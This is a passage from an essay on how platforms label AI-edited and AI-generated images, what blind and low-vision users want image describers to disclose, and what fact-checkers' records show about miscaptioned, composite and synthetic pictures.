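Instagram's labels had almost nothing to do with how much a picture had changed. It labelled a photo with a speck removed but not one with a new sky, though a new sky can make a wet afternoon look fine. The imaginary photographer and PetaPixel used different tools on their lamp posts, but both tools run on Adobe's Firefly model. Generative Remove was still in early access, and Adobe hadn't yet connected it to Content Credentials, so its files contained only an obscure field with the word "firefly",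 while Generative Fill wrote a signed C2PA record.

The record showed that someone had used a generative tool, but not how much the tool had changed. Meta made the problem worse by putting the same label, "Made with AI", on pictures created with generative AI and pictures edited with it, even though IPTC already had a separate term for each. A reader who saw that label on the Mount Fuji photograph could fairly conclude that the mountain view was invented.

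Adobe's Andy Parsons argued for a different threshold, under which platforms would say "made with AI" only when AI had generated the whole image, and would otherwise let people open the edit history. The speck and rubbish bin edits would then not have been labelled "made with AI", but a pistol added by generative fill would also have had no prominent label, because the rest of the photograph was real. Parsons's threshold is a good rule for when a describer should call an image "AI-generated", but it is a poor way to decide when to warn.

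### A new name, then a menu

In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". In a case study for the industry group Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta explained that the old label had surprised creators who had made only minor AI edits. The new wording was less accusatory, but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) noted that Meta applied it to the same pictures as before. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Engadget (*Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*) that tapping the label would still open a generic explanation of generative AI, so viewers still couldn't learn from it whether AI had removed a speck or added a mountain.

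Meta later began to label AI-created and AI-modified pictures differently. According to a help page that predates its latest rules, Meta puts "AI info" directly on a post if the signals indicate that AI created the picture, and in the post's menu if they indicate only that AI modified it. The page gives AI resizing and recolouring as examples of edits that can leave a signal, so a picture with such a signal may have changed very little.

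This arrangement is better for photographers, and it resembles the distinction between flagging an edit and mentioning it neutrally. But it still sorts pictures by whether AI created them or only edited them, so a generated picture of an imaginary beach gets a notice on the post, while a real street scene with a pistol added by AI gets a line in a menu.

### Wrong labels in September 2026

The same complaints returned two years later. Instagram labelled photographs after people had used the design program Canva to remove a background, and one user got a label after erasing a small stain. Instagram also labelled a picture that the social media manager of About Face, a cosmetics brand, had taken with an iPhone and lightly edited in Apple's Photos app. TecnoAndroid's *Instagram etichetta come AI le foto scattate con iPhone* points out that background removal uses a much older kind of AI, which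 finds the outline of an object and needn't generate anything.

Canva admitted that some of its assistive tools had wrongly added generative-AI metadata to files and said it had fixed the fault, but some users still reported labels afterwards. Labels also appeared on pictures with metadata that forbids their use in AI training, according to Arab 48's *إنستغرام" يخطئ في تصنيف صور حقيقية على أنها مولدة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Verge. The exact cause of the errors remained unclear.

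The file for Yan's photograph correctly recorded a generative edit, which Meta then exaggerated in its label, whereas Canva's files contained a false statement about the tool. A describer could avoid Meta's exaggeration by reporting the edit more carefully, but it would repeat Canva's false statement unless it had other evidence. A valid signature wouldn't help, because it identifies who signed the record without proving that every entry is correct.

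In tests reported by TecnoAndroid, Instagram also failed to label images from Google's Gemini, although they carried both C2PA metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark. Only signals from Meta's own AI tools reliably triggered the label.

### How little a missing label tells anyone

Other platforms miss many generated pictures too. In its first audit, the online publication Indicator uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and again got inconsistent results. Labelling had improved somewhat. According to IPTC's summary, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

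Suppose that 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are synthetic, and that the platform labels 33% of those and no real photographs. It labels six or seven pictures, and about 13 of the remaining 93 are synthetic. An unlabelled picture therefore has roughly a 14% chance of being synthetic, compared with 20% for pictures in the feed overall. The 20% is invented, and the audit's mix of posts may not match an ordinary feed. Still, a describer shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that a picture is real.

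The audits concern AI-generated posts, so they don't show whether YouTube or TikTok labels edits such as a retouched face or a removed object. A platform could label every generated video correctly and still handle small edits as badly as Instagram did in 2024.

### Meta's rules since December 2026

Meta changed its rules again on 2 December 2026 and now requires creators to label AI-generated images that someone could reasonably mistake for real photographs. According to ETV Bharat's *Instagram Makes AI Labels Compulsory For Realistic Photos Under New Meta Rules* (2026), the previous requirement covered only realistic video and audio. Cartoons, other plainly artificial pictures, and posts with only minor AI editing need no label.

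Posts that Meta identifies as AI are now labeled "AI content", while "AI info" stays in a menu, according to Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*. If a realistic picture lacks a required label, Meta stops recommending it to people who don't follow the account. Creators can add the label or ask for a review. Instagram also warns them before they post if it finds AI signals in the file, so they can catch a wrong label early.

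Some platforms also label accounts. Instagram announced in August that it would use the label "AI-generated profile" for accounts that feature AI-generated people, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Facebook has adopted "AI-generated Page". A describer could use these account labels to interpret a portrait that has no label of its own.

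The new threshold is much closer to what a viewer needs than the old one. The realistic airport explosion from the morning feed requires a label, while the minister's head on a baby's body probably doesn't. The speck should be exempt as a minor edit, though "minor" is as vague here as in the EU's guidelines. Engadget also notes that some AI editing tools will still trigger warnings, and Meta admits that its technology makes mistakes. The rule still doesn't cover the composite of the politician and the fraudster if someone made it without AI.

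Meta has also started labelling some real photographs. According to Qatar Day's *Instagram Limits Reach of Undisclosed Realistic AI-Generated Content* (2026), Instagram puts a "Captured with a camera" label on pictures that it can verify came from a camera and that have had only minor edits, such as cropping or brightness changes. PetaPixel had argued in 2024 that Instagram should look for proof that a picture was unedited. Google has taken a similar approach to Meta's with the Pixel 10.

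With a camera label, Instagram doesn't have to guess whether a small AI edit matters. Most pictures go unlabelled, but ETV Bharat reports that a missing camera label doesn't mean that AI made the picture. The weak point is the list of permitted edits, because the misleadingly cropped rally photograph could still qualify for the label.

### Stricter treatment for generated people in adverts

Meta's December rule covers unpaid posts, not adverts, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Facebook và Instagram hạn chế đề xuất nội dung do AI tạo* notes. Under separate rules for adverts, Meta labels images that advertisers create or significantly edit with its generative tools, for instance by generating a new background. It exempts minor changes such as resizing and colour correction.

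According to Meta's British help page, the label's position also depends on what the picture shows. "AI info" normally sits in the advert's menu, but moves to the top, beside the word "Sponsored", if the image includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. Viewers may be more likely to draw conclusions from a person who appears to use a product than from a generated backdrop. A describer could likewise mention a generated person in its first sentence and leave a generated backdrop for a follow-up question.

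The British help page exempts adverts made with other companies' tools, while Meta's American page includes them. The American page also says only that a label will "sometimes" appear beside "Sponsored", without mentioning photorealistic people. The same advert could therefore be labelled differently depending on which page describes current practice. The rules are stricter for adverts about elections, politics and social issues, where advertisers must disclose their use of AI themselves.

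The exemption for colour correction would also cover edits to a photo of a jumper that a shopper is choosing by colour. A describer that knows what the user is shopping for could flag those edits.

### What reaches the describer

An image describer could use the metadata in the file, the label on the post and the details in the menu. It is unclear whether Be My AI, Microsoft's Seeing AI, Gemini in TalkBack or Meta's automatic alt text uses any of them. If a describer still works from pixels alone, as tools did in 2024 according to Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, it will miss even a valid, signed record that software generated the picture of the airport explosion.

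Google puts two kinds of mark on the pictures Gemini generates, but neither helps a listener unless the general chatbot describing the picture checks for it. A chatbot may be able to read one company's watermark but not another's, so when it reports "no watermark found", it would need to say which watermark it checked for.

The information available to a describer also depends on how it receives the picture. If a user sends an app a screenshot of an Instagram post, the screenshot won't include the original image's metadata. The app may still be able to read the words "AI content" aloud if they appear in the screenshot, but it can't read information in the menu unless the user opened the menu before taking the screenshot. In May 2024 Instagram showed its AI labels only in the mobile app, so a screenshot from a desktop browser would have contained no label. A describer that received the original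 file or could read the whole post would have more information.

When a record survives, the describer should report no more than it contains. For the market photograph, it could say "The file's record shows that someone used a generative AI tool on part of this picture." This wording is neutral and accurate whether the tool removed a speck or a lamp post. "This picture was made with AI" would repeat Meta's 2024 mistake. The label "Captured with a camera" needs similar care. It could be true of the old flood photograph if that came from a supported camera, but reading it aloud without commenting on the date could make the claim that the photograph shows last night's flood more believable.

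## What blind users and sighted viewers say counts as manipulation

Labels and edit records help only people who notice them. In interview studies, blind and low-vision users rarely notice current platform labels, but most want to know when AI has made a picture. They disagree about where that information should appear and how much of it they want to hear. Research with sighted viewers has produced a measure of how drastic the retouching in a portrait looks. The interviews mostly concern pictures made entirely by AI, so they provide less evidence about crops, filters and composites.

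### Twelve AI-made posts

For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people in the United States by video call. Participants shared their screens while they opened posts from a set of 12 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. AI had made or altered all 12, and each had some sign of this, such as a hashtag or a platform label. The researchers noted which signs participants used unprompted, then pointed out the ones they had missed.

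| Sign that AI was involved | BLV participants who used it (of 13) | Sighted participants who used it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Description | 3 | 8 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Watermark | 0 | 8 |
| One-line platform label | 0 | 5 |
| Notice inside an expandable description | 1 | 1 |
| Label that rotates with the location | 0 | 1 |

BLV participants did about as well as sighted ones with titles and hashtags, which are ordinary text. Screen readers couldn't read the watermarks or the captions, such as "AI commercial", that creators had placed inside a video. The one-line label is text, but a BLV participant said the page had no proper headings to lead him to it. The rotating label needs a fairer test, because it appeared only in Instagram's mobile app and most participants used laptops.

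Ten of the 12 posts were video or audio. One blind participant said she had to follow the video and her screen reader at the same time, a problem that a still picture doesn't cause. Blind and low-vision users might therefore notice more labels on photographs than they did on these posts, though they would still miss the watermarks.

Misinformation warnings have similar problems. Sharevski and Zeidieh interviewed 13 blind or low-vision TikTok users for *I Don't Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth* and found that TikTok's warning cues were inaccessible to them. An earlier study by the same pair, cited by Ide and colleagues, found that warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users. Many of them had not noticed the labels, according to *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025). An image describer could help many users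 just by reading existing labels aloud, even before its developers attempt detection.

### "Not the job of alt text"

One of the two still-image posts in the interviews showed Aitana Lopez, an AI-made influencer, in a New York subway station. Instagram's alt text described a model standing confidently against a black pillar. A blind or low-vision participant was pleased to find a description, but it didn't mention AI, so anyone who relied on it could reasonably conclude that a real woman had stood in a real station.

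One participant, who was blind and worked in digital accessibility, said that mentioning AI was "not the job of alt text". She said that alt text exists to describe what is visible and doesn't work on videos, and that automatic descriptions are too unreliable to depend on. Facebook had once described a picture of a dog in her lap as a child and a cat. She wanted a heading on the page instead to say that the content was AI-generated, with the details underneath.

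Another blind participant thought image descriptions were a good place for the information. He pointed out that some automatic descriptions already end with a note that software wrote them, and suggested that a similar note could say that AI had made the picture.

For *From Provenance to Aberrations*, Das, Fiannaca and colleagues (2024) asked 16 screen reader users what alt text for AI-made images should contain. One participant gave a more principled reply to the first reason. She said alt text should include whatever is in the image, including a watermark. She thought it could perhaps also say that AI had made the picture if a sighted person could easily tell.

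This reply works for visible evidence but doesn't cover metadata, which sighted people can't see in the picture either. The accessibility specialist's second reason is strongest when software guesses from the pixels that AI was involved, since that guess could be as wrong as the description in the example of the child and the cat. The reason is much weaker when the software reads out a platform's label or a signed record. Her third reason doesn't apply to photographs.

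The objection also matters less for an image describer than for a web author who has one alt text field to fill. A describer can describe the picture and then report its origin in a separate sentence. Developers should word that sentence as "AI made this picture" rather than "AI-generated", because Das and colleagues warn that when AI has written the description, listeners may not know whether "AI-generated" refers to the description or the picture.

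### What screen reader users put in their own alt text

In spring 2023, Das and colleagues collected pictures from 16 sighted people who made images with AI, and prepared four descriptions of each: one written by the creator, one written by accessibility experts, one produced by a captioning model, and the prompt the creator had typed to generate the picture. Each screen reader user compared the four descriptions for each of four pictures and then wrote an ideal version.

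Twenty-seven of the pictures had a visible watermark naming the AI model. The creators mentioned the watermark in only five of their original descriptions but in 16 of their ideal ones. Screen reader users included it for 23 of the pictures.

The method probably made this demand look stronger than it was. The expert descriptions always mentioned a visible watermark, and most participants wrote their ideal version by adapting one of the four texts. Of the 64 ideal versions by screen reader users, 27 were closest to the expert text. Some people may have kept the watermark sentence simply because it was already there.

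The interviews are better evidence of the demand. Most participants wanted to be told when AI had made a picture. One might have used such pictures in his own posts and didn't want to be caught out when someone mentioned a watermark he knew nothing about. Another remembered a realistic AI picture of Barack Obama and Angela Merkel dancing on a beach, and worried about what such pictures could do if unlabelled. A few were less interested, including one who said she probably wouldn't pay attention to a watermark.

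The wording of AI disclosures caused more trouble than the principle of disclosing AI use. The expert description of a picture of a robot painter said that the AI model's name was written in the corner, and one listener wondered whether that was the robot's name. In the interviews by Ide and colleagues, the accessibility specialist dismissed YouTube's notice about "altered or synthetic content" as legalese. Another BLV participant thought it meant that someone had edited the video, but didn't realize that AI was involved. A describer that repeats a model's name or a platform's legal wording could confuse its users too.

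### First sentence or last?

Das and colleagues recommend putting a note about the picture's origin at the end of the alt text, where people can easily skip it. Most blind and low-vision participants who discussed timing with Ide and colleagues wanted to hear about AI before the content began. One said that a video's sound would drown out a later notice, and another said that people pay most attention at the start. A sighted participant preferred a notice afterwards, because an earlier one could bias people.

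Still pictures don't have the sound problem, but the point about attention still applies. A screen reader user can move to the next post after half a sentence. If a description of the airport explosion from the morning feed doesn't mention until the end that software generated the image, some users will move on believing the explosion happened. The same delay does little harm for a generated picture of a hippo in a medieval manuscript, one of the images in the alt text study. A flag should therefore come at the start of a description, while a neutral mention can usually wait until the end.

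### The sixth finger

Image generators sometimes make visible mistakes, such as fused fingers or unreadable lettering. One creator told Das and colleagues that an extra finger might reveal that a picture was artificial. Screen reader users disagreed about whether descriptions should mention such mistakes. Some liked to know about strange details, especially if they planned to publish the picture. Another called such descriptions "useless verbosity" because the mistakes were often small and had nothing to do with the picture's meaning.

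Participants were also wary of interpretation. One picture showed flowers whose petals resembled hands making sign language. A participant was happy to hear that the hand shapes were unusual and had no clear palms, but he rejected an added remark about AI errors as "just opinion". Screen reader users described errors in three of their ideal texts and never called them AI errors. Three texts are very few, but one participant showed similar caution when objecting to the word "sad" for a hooded figure at a tombstone, because the figure's face wasn't visible.

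This suggests that a describer should say "the hand has six fingers" and let the listener draw the conclusion, but that works only for listeners who know that a sixth finger can be a sign of AI. Nine of the 16 screen reader users hadn't known what AI images were before the study in 2023. Far more people know now, but someone who has never seen a generated picture may still not connect the finger with AI.

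Das and colleagues suggest hedged wording, such as adding "possibly" before "AI-generated image". A describer could also give the observation behind the inference, as in "The hand has six fingers, which may mean that AI made this picture." The user can then judge the evidence and understand why the description mentions fingers.

### How certain a warning should sound

In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), 26 blind people who regularly used describers and similar apps had mixed opinions about whether they wanted to hear how confident the software was. One participant, whose app had once identified her cat as a rattlesnake, would have liked to hear that it was only 10% sure. Another said that if a scanned document got a low score, he would know to find someone to read it to him. A third preferred words such as "possible" to numbers, and wanted to know which part of the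 document was doubtful.

Others saw little use in it. One participant said that an app either worked or didn't, and that she was too busy for explanations. Another doubted that the scores could mean anything, because an app has no original to check its measurements against.

That last objection applies especially to edits, since a describer rarely has the original picture. Saying that a photograph is "80% likely to be edited" would also be of little use, because almost every photograph is edited. The request for a location is easier to satisfy and more useful, because a listener who hears "The area around the man's right hand may have been altered" knows what to ask about next.

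The same participants had developed their own checks. They shook cans to tell beans from corn, recognised a shirt by its fabric, and asked sighted people about anything important. One rang a phone number that Be My AI had read out, to see whether his office phone would ring, and reached the school counsellor instead. When an app named an unfamiliar brand, another participant looked it up online. Of these checks, only asking someone and searching online would help with a news picture, and a sighted friend couldn't tell when a flood happened just by looking at the picture.

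### Retouching from one to five

*A Perceptual Metric for Photo Retouching* (Kee and Farid, 2011) presents a score for how much a picture of a person has been retouched, based on sighted viewers' judgements of portraits before and after editing. The software estimates two kinds of change between the original and the retouched version.

Geometric changes move parts of the face or body. Examples from Dartmouth College's *Virtual reality Dartmouth researchers challenge photo retouching rating system* (2011) include slimming legs, making a face more symmetrical and correcting posture. Photometric changes affect tone and texture, for example by removing wrinkles, blemishes or bags under the eyes. In the morning feed, the gym advert's slimmed waist is mainly a geometric change. The selfie has both kinds, because the filter enlarged the eyes and smoothed the skin.

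The software combines statistics on these changes into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for heavier retouching. To check the scores, the researchers had 390 people compare and rank 468 pairs of before-and-after pictures, according to Live Science's *'Perfect' Celebrity Photos to Get Reality Check*. The scores matched people's ratings well.

Farid wanted a scale because he thought simple labels wouldn't distinguish a cropped and lightened photo from one that had undergone "digital plastic surgery" (The Dartmouth, *Professor investigates role of altered images*, 2012). The French and Norwegian advertising laws have this weakness, since they require the same label for a slightly slimmed waist and a completely rebuilt body. Meta's original "Made with AI" label had it too.

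The score also has clear failures. HBW Insight reports that observers considered some changes important even though the software scored them low, such as makeup added to a woman's bare face and a large gap filled in a man's teeth. Like the pistol in Meding and Sorge's altered picture, the new teeth were a small but important change. In other cases, the software found a large change that looked trivial to people.

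The observers rated how much someone's appearance had changed, but a describer also needs to know whether the picture would mislead anyone. Even a perfect match with the ratings would leave that out. A film poster could score 5 without deceiving anyone who knows how film posters look, while a dating profile photo could score 2 and still mislead a potential date.

The pairs came mainly from the websites of professional retouchers advertising their work. They probably displayed their more impressive transformations, so the scores may apply less well to phone filters. The observers also saw both versions, while someone scrolling through a feed sees only the retouched one.

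A describer also can't calculate the score from the finished picture alone. *Information Distance based Photoshop Metric*, a later proposal, uses different mathematics but still needs the original. An editing program has both versions, so it could calculate the score when the user saves the picture and store it in the file's edit record. A describer could then report "heavy retouching" instead of treating every retouched portrait alike. For now, a describer without such a score could report visible signs of retouching, but should be careful about saying how heavy the retouching is.

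### Parodies, invented people and ordinary filters

Some of the people who spoke to Ide and colleagues also found simple labels too vague. A sighted participant wanted to know whether AI had made the voice, the image or only the background. Another sighted participant couldn't tell from the label on a virtual influencer's post whether the influencer was invented or a real person who edited her photos. If she is real, a neutral mention of the editing is usually enough. If she is invented, the description needs to make that clear, because a listener might otherwise message her thinking she is a real person.

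Some participants wanted labels to separate parody from misinformation and impersonation. This is harder than reporting how much AI was used, which a good edit record might show. One post was a satirical conversation between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, full of internet memes. Its images were visibly pieced together, and the researchers expected sighted people to recognise this easily. They thought BLV users might at first take the convincing voices for real speech, then realise from the content that it was a joke. A describer could help by mentioning the crude joins in such a picture, because they show that it wasn't meant to pass for a photograph.

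The interviews offer only indirect evidence about ordinary edits. The most relevant comment came from a screen reader user who told Das and colleagues that he liked to know whether a picture was black and white, because he might otherwise misjudge its age or mood. A black-and-white filter on a photograph taken last week could cause the same mistakes if a describer reported the lack of colour but not the filter. Another participant thought descriptions of style were repetitive until she learned how many styles an AI image could have.

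What people want to know about appearance also depends on where they encounter the picture. Xie and colleagues cite a finding by Stangl and colleagues that visually impaired people wanted to know hair colour on dating websites. A filter that changes someone's hair from brown to red therefore probably matters more there than in a friend's holiday album. Xie and colleagues also found that Be My AI sometimes got people's ages wrong. A skin-smoothing filter could make this worse, and the user might hear "a woman in her twenties" without learning that a filter had removed her wrinkles.

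Das and colleagues propose that software could detect filters and editing and report them to screen reader users who opt in. This seems a good default for a friend's selfie, because most users don't have to hear about every smoothed cheek and curious users can still find out more. Opt-in is less suitable for the gym advert, where the edit affects what customers expect to get for their money.

People may also use an opt-in feature less than they expect. Several BLV participants told Ide and colleagues that they usually checked the comments when something seemed suspicious, but only one did so without prompting in the session. This isn't surprising, because the route to the comments was long with a screen reader, but it is a reason to treat stated preferences with caution. The two studies, one with 13 BLV participants and the other with 16 screen reader users, are also too small to show what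 share of all BLV users would want a given warning.

Every post and picture in both studies involved AI, so "AI made this" was always at least partly the right thing to disclose. Participants never had to say whether a genuine flood photograph with the wrong date counted as manipulated. That case would test these preferences most, because a listener who wants to know only about AI would get no warning about the date, while one who cares about being misled would probably want that warning more than any other.

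## What fact-checkers' records show about false captions, composites and satire

Most of what blind and low-vision users have told researchers about manipulation concerns AI. Fact-checkers, by contrast, record pictures that people have shared with false claims. In the most common kind up to the end of 2023, the false part was what someone said about the picture, so it required no AI and often no editing. Synthetic images have become much more common in these records since then.

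### 135,838 fact-checks

For *AMMeBa* (2024), Dufour, Pathak and colleagues started with 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP. Most of the team worked at Google, and the rest at fact-checking organisations and Duke University. Every fact-check had ClaimReview tags, which let software recognise the article as a fact-check. Between November 2021 and November 2023, 83 trained raters in India and the United States read and classified the fact-checks.

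The raters first decided whether each claim depended on a picture, video or recording. A picture counted if the claim would make no sense, lose its evidence or become much weaker without it. They then looked at the picture in the original post or an archived copy, because fact-checkers often mark the copies on their own pages as fake. They took the fact-checker's verdict as true and didn't judge the claim themselves. In this way they classified about 46,600 pairings of a claim with a picture, using three categories that can overlap:

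- Content manipulation means that someone altered the pixels, or generated them, to support the false claim, and that the change looks like part of the scene. AI images are one type. The others are altered lettering on objects, fake news banners and general edits of the Photoshop kind.
- Context manipulation means that someone gave a false account of what the picture shows or where it came from. The pixels are often untouched. Miscaptioned photographs belong here.
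- Text-based images spell out a false claim in words, and any photograph behind the words is irrelevant to it.

Retouching counts as manipulation in AMMeBa only if it supports the false claim. If someone attaches a portrait with smoothed skin to a false story about vaccines, the raters ignore the smoothing. This rule is close to the distinction between routine and material edits, but a fact-checker had already told the raters what the claim was and why it was false, and an image describer doesn't have that information.

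### The record up to November 2023

About 80% of the more recent claims depended on some kind of media. Among images, context manipulation was the largest category throughout the period with enough data to tell, followed by text-based images and then content manipulation. Dufour and colleagues point out that this order runs from easiest to hardest to make; a false caption, for example, requires no image editing.

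AI images were a tiny share of content manipulations until early 2023, but within months they were nearly as common as altered lettering or general edits. False context was still more common than all the altered pictures together, so AMMeBa doesn't support 404 Media's claim, in *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector*, that most image-based disinformation was now AI-generated.

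In most of the context manipulations, someone had written the false claim on the picture itself, though Dufour and colleagues concede that the breadth of this category may inflate the figure. Image describers routinely read such words aloud, so a listener who hears "A flooded street. Last night in Valencia." can't tell that someone added the second part to the picture. Saying "Someone has added the words 'Last night in Valencia'" takes a second longer but keeps the claim separate from the description.

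### Synthetic images since 2023

The best later figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers covers the EU and Norway. The table combines counts from EDMO (2025), its Belgian and Luxembourg branch EDMO BELUX (2026), and Sol's *Desinformação sobre alterações climáticas aumenta na Europa* (2026).

| Month | Fact-checks published | Involving AI | Share |
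|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |

The share was about 20% in January and March 2026 and fell in April and May before rising again. It rose from December to July mainly because the total fell, while the number of AI cases barely changed. Thirty-eight organisations contributed in December, according to EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026), but only 30 in July. EDMO's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network collects its data through a monthly questionnaire to members, so the totals depend partly on who replies. The rise from October to December is more convincing, because AI cases rose while the total fell.

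The rise is steeper in Britain, where Full Fact's *What's the harm?* reports that 24% of the charity's fact-checks between January 2025 and March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier. The share can be even higher during a war. Twenty-six days into the war between Iran and the US and Israel, an Indian fact-checking team had found AI visuals in nearly half of the claims it had covered, according to The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*. The team also saw fewer old, unrelated clips than in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so AI fakes may be replacing some miscaptioned footage.

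None of these later figures is a share of pictures alone, because they include video and audio, and EDMO's totals count every fact-check, even those of claims made only in words. Unlike AMMeBa's sorting, they can't show whether synthetic images have overtaken false captions. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists the five most widely circulated false stories of September 2026, describing three as misleading content, one as AI-generated and one as either. A describer that warned only about AI would probably still miss a large part of what fact-checkers find.

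### What fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, that seem to matter and that they can check, so their records aren't a random sample of what is online. If 1,000 miscaptioned photographs and 1,000 synthetic images were circulating, and fact-checkers examined 10% of the photographs and 20% of the synthetic images, their records would contain twice as many synthetic images even though the two were equally common.

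Dufour and colleagues calculated the average number of fact-checks per picture, which they called the "Hype Index". For AI images, it rose sharply in early 2023, then fell back to about the level of ordinary edited pictures. The researchers removed duplicates before counting types, so a picture with ten fact-checks counted once. But excitement about AI images probably also led fact-checkers to choose them for checking, and removing duplicates can't correct for that.

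Other biases work in the opposite direction. 404 Media argues that AI fakes are undercounted because they are much easier to make than to check. AMMeBa's raters also recorded AI only when the fact-check mentioned it, and the team saw hallmarks of AI in some pictures that the fact-checkers hadn't identified as AI-generated.

Fact-checkers' records contain almost no ordinary edited pictures. A fact-check starts with a false claim, so fact-checkers have no reason to write about a friend's amber-tinted beach photo. The records are therefore good evidence of how false pictures work, but they don't show what share of the pictures in a user's feed is misleading.

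View counts are also weak evidence of harm. Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content, which Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* describes as a snapshot. They asked whether each piece created a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believed it for it to have a specific effect, and whether those people could act on it. Ninety-four pieces passed the first test, but only 46 had real potential to cause specific harm. More than half of the pieces with over a million views had little such potential. A fake video of an MP defecting to another party had far fewer views, yet it came up in Prime Minister's Questions. A describer that flagged content by popularity would have ranked those widely viewed pieces above the MP video.

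### A Singapore hotel in Kenya

One of AMMeBa's examples is a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that somebody presented as the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Describing it as "three tall towers joined at the top by a long deck" would be accurate but would not correct the caption. Nothing in the image itself is false, so someone has to compare the building with the caption to find the error. The building is famous enough to identify from the image, and a describer that named it would at least let the listener notice the conflict.

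In a harder example, someone shared a picture of a petrol station's price display as a record of current prices, when the display was in a testing mode. Neither the picture nor the caption showed this, so a describer could read every digit correctly and make the false claim more convincing.

AMMeBa sorts false context by whether it misstates the date, the place, the identity of someone or something, or the circumstances, such as a celebration passed off as a riot. About 40% of cases fit none of its subcategories. The old flood photograph from the morning feed is a date case, which fact-checkers usually expose with a reverse image search for earlier copies online. If they find a copy from three years ago, the photograph can't have been taken last night. Software can partly automate the search for such conflicts, though Dufour and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved. Sol reports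 that real pictures were still being shared out of context in July 2026, exaggerating the effects of heat.

### The fifth activist

In January 2020 the Associated Press distributed a photograph of four young climate activists, including Greta Thunberg, at Davos in Switzerland. The agency had cropped out a fifth, Vanessa Nakate, a Ugandan and the only Black woman in the group. It first said that the photographer had cropped the picture for its composition, because the building behind Nakate was distracting, and later apologised.

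"Four young women stand in front of snowy mountains" would have been a correct description of the cropped picture, but it would have given the listener the same false idea of the group that a sighted reader got. Nakate exposed the crop herself because she knew she had been there, and the wider photograph confirmed it. If the caption had named all five women, a describer could have noticed that the picture showed only four.

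The agency's rules allow cropping, and this crop could mislead even if nobody intended it to. AMMeBa has no separate category for crops, so it can't show how common misleading crops are. Its closest category covers unusual kinds of false context, including claims that leave out something necessary.

### Half a real photograph

A picture that spread in September 2026 put Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner side by side to compare their appearance. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the Trump half was a real photograph, taken at the National Cathedral on 21 January 2025, and that the Jenner half was AI-generated. An invisible watermark showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools.

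A describer would probably say "Photographs of Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner side by side", but only the image of Trump is a photograph. Calling the whole picture AI-generated would also be wrong. The evidence was in the picture, but only software could detect it. A describer with access to the right detector could say "The image on Jenner's side was made with AI," and should do so early, because the comparison is the point of the post.

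The side-by-side layout isn't suspicious in itself. Time describes a meme that pairs a photograph with a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in which a character says she has opened the door to the past. This meme also combines two pictures, but nobody would mistake it for evidence of anything.

In an altered photograph of the town hall in Odemira, Portugal, the changes blended into the scene. According to RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar*, it showed the flags of Bangladesh, India and Nepal on the building, and the caption said that Portugal's flag had come down because the Portuguese were now a minority there. Polígrafo's fact-checkers established that the town had not replaced the flag. A neutral description listing the three flags would repeat the lie, and the caption would then seem to explain why they were there. The evidence against both the image and the caption was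 at the town hall.

### Two leaders in the rubble

In March 2026 people shared a picture of rescuers pulling Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from rubble after American and Israeli strikes. The Quint's fact-checkers judged it synthetic. They thought the chair and turban looked deliberately arranged, and the detection tool Hive Moderation gave the picture a score of 90% for AI. They also found that AI had made a picture of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a similar situation.

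The plain descriptions would be nearly identical: "Rescuers lift an injured man from the ruins of a building." But The Quint refers to Khamenei as Iran's late leader, so the fake scene involving him was built around a real death, while the other picture supported false reports that Netanyahu had died. "AI probably made this picture" is true of both. The describer shouldn't add that the event never happened, because a fake picture doesn't prove that.

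The evidence against the Khamenei picture came mostly from the pixels and wasn't very strong, since an odd chair could have an innocent explanation and a detector's score can be wrong. Visible mistakes are also becoming rarer. In Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, an Associated Press verification editor said that old signs such as extra fingers no longer appear in the more sophisticated fakes. Watermarks help when present, and were the strongest evidence in 36 of Full Fact's 112 cases.

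A reverse image search is less useful for a synthetic image than for a miscaptioned photograph, because there is no original to find. WTOP News' *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (2026) points out that the search can still lead to the account that first posted the picture, which may specialise in AI content.

Ordinary details can sometimes expose a fake better than strange ones. Jauns.lv's *Protesti, kuru nemaz nebija* describes a fake protest video in which a reporter held a microphone with the logo of RTP, Portugal's public broadcaster, while the on-screen graphics imitated a different channel. The video also showed buildings where the river Tagus flows. A describer that mentioned only "a reporter" and "a crowd" would omit these details, but one that named both broadcasters would give a Portuguese listener good reason to be suspicious.

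### A joke without its setting

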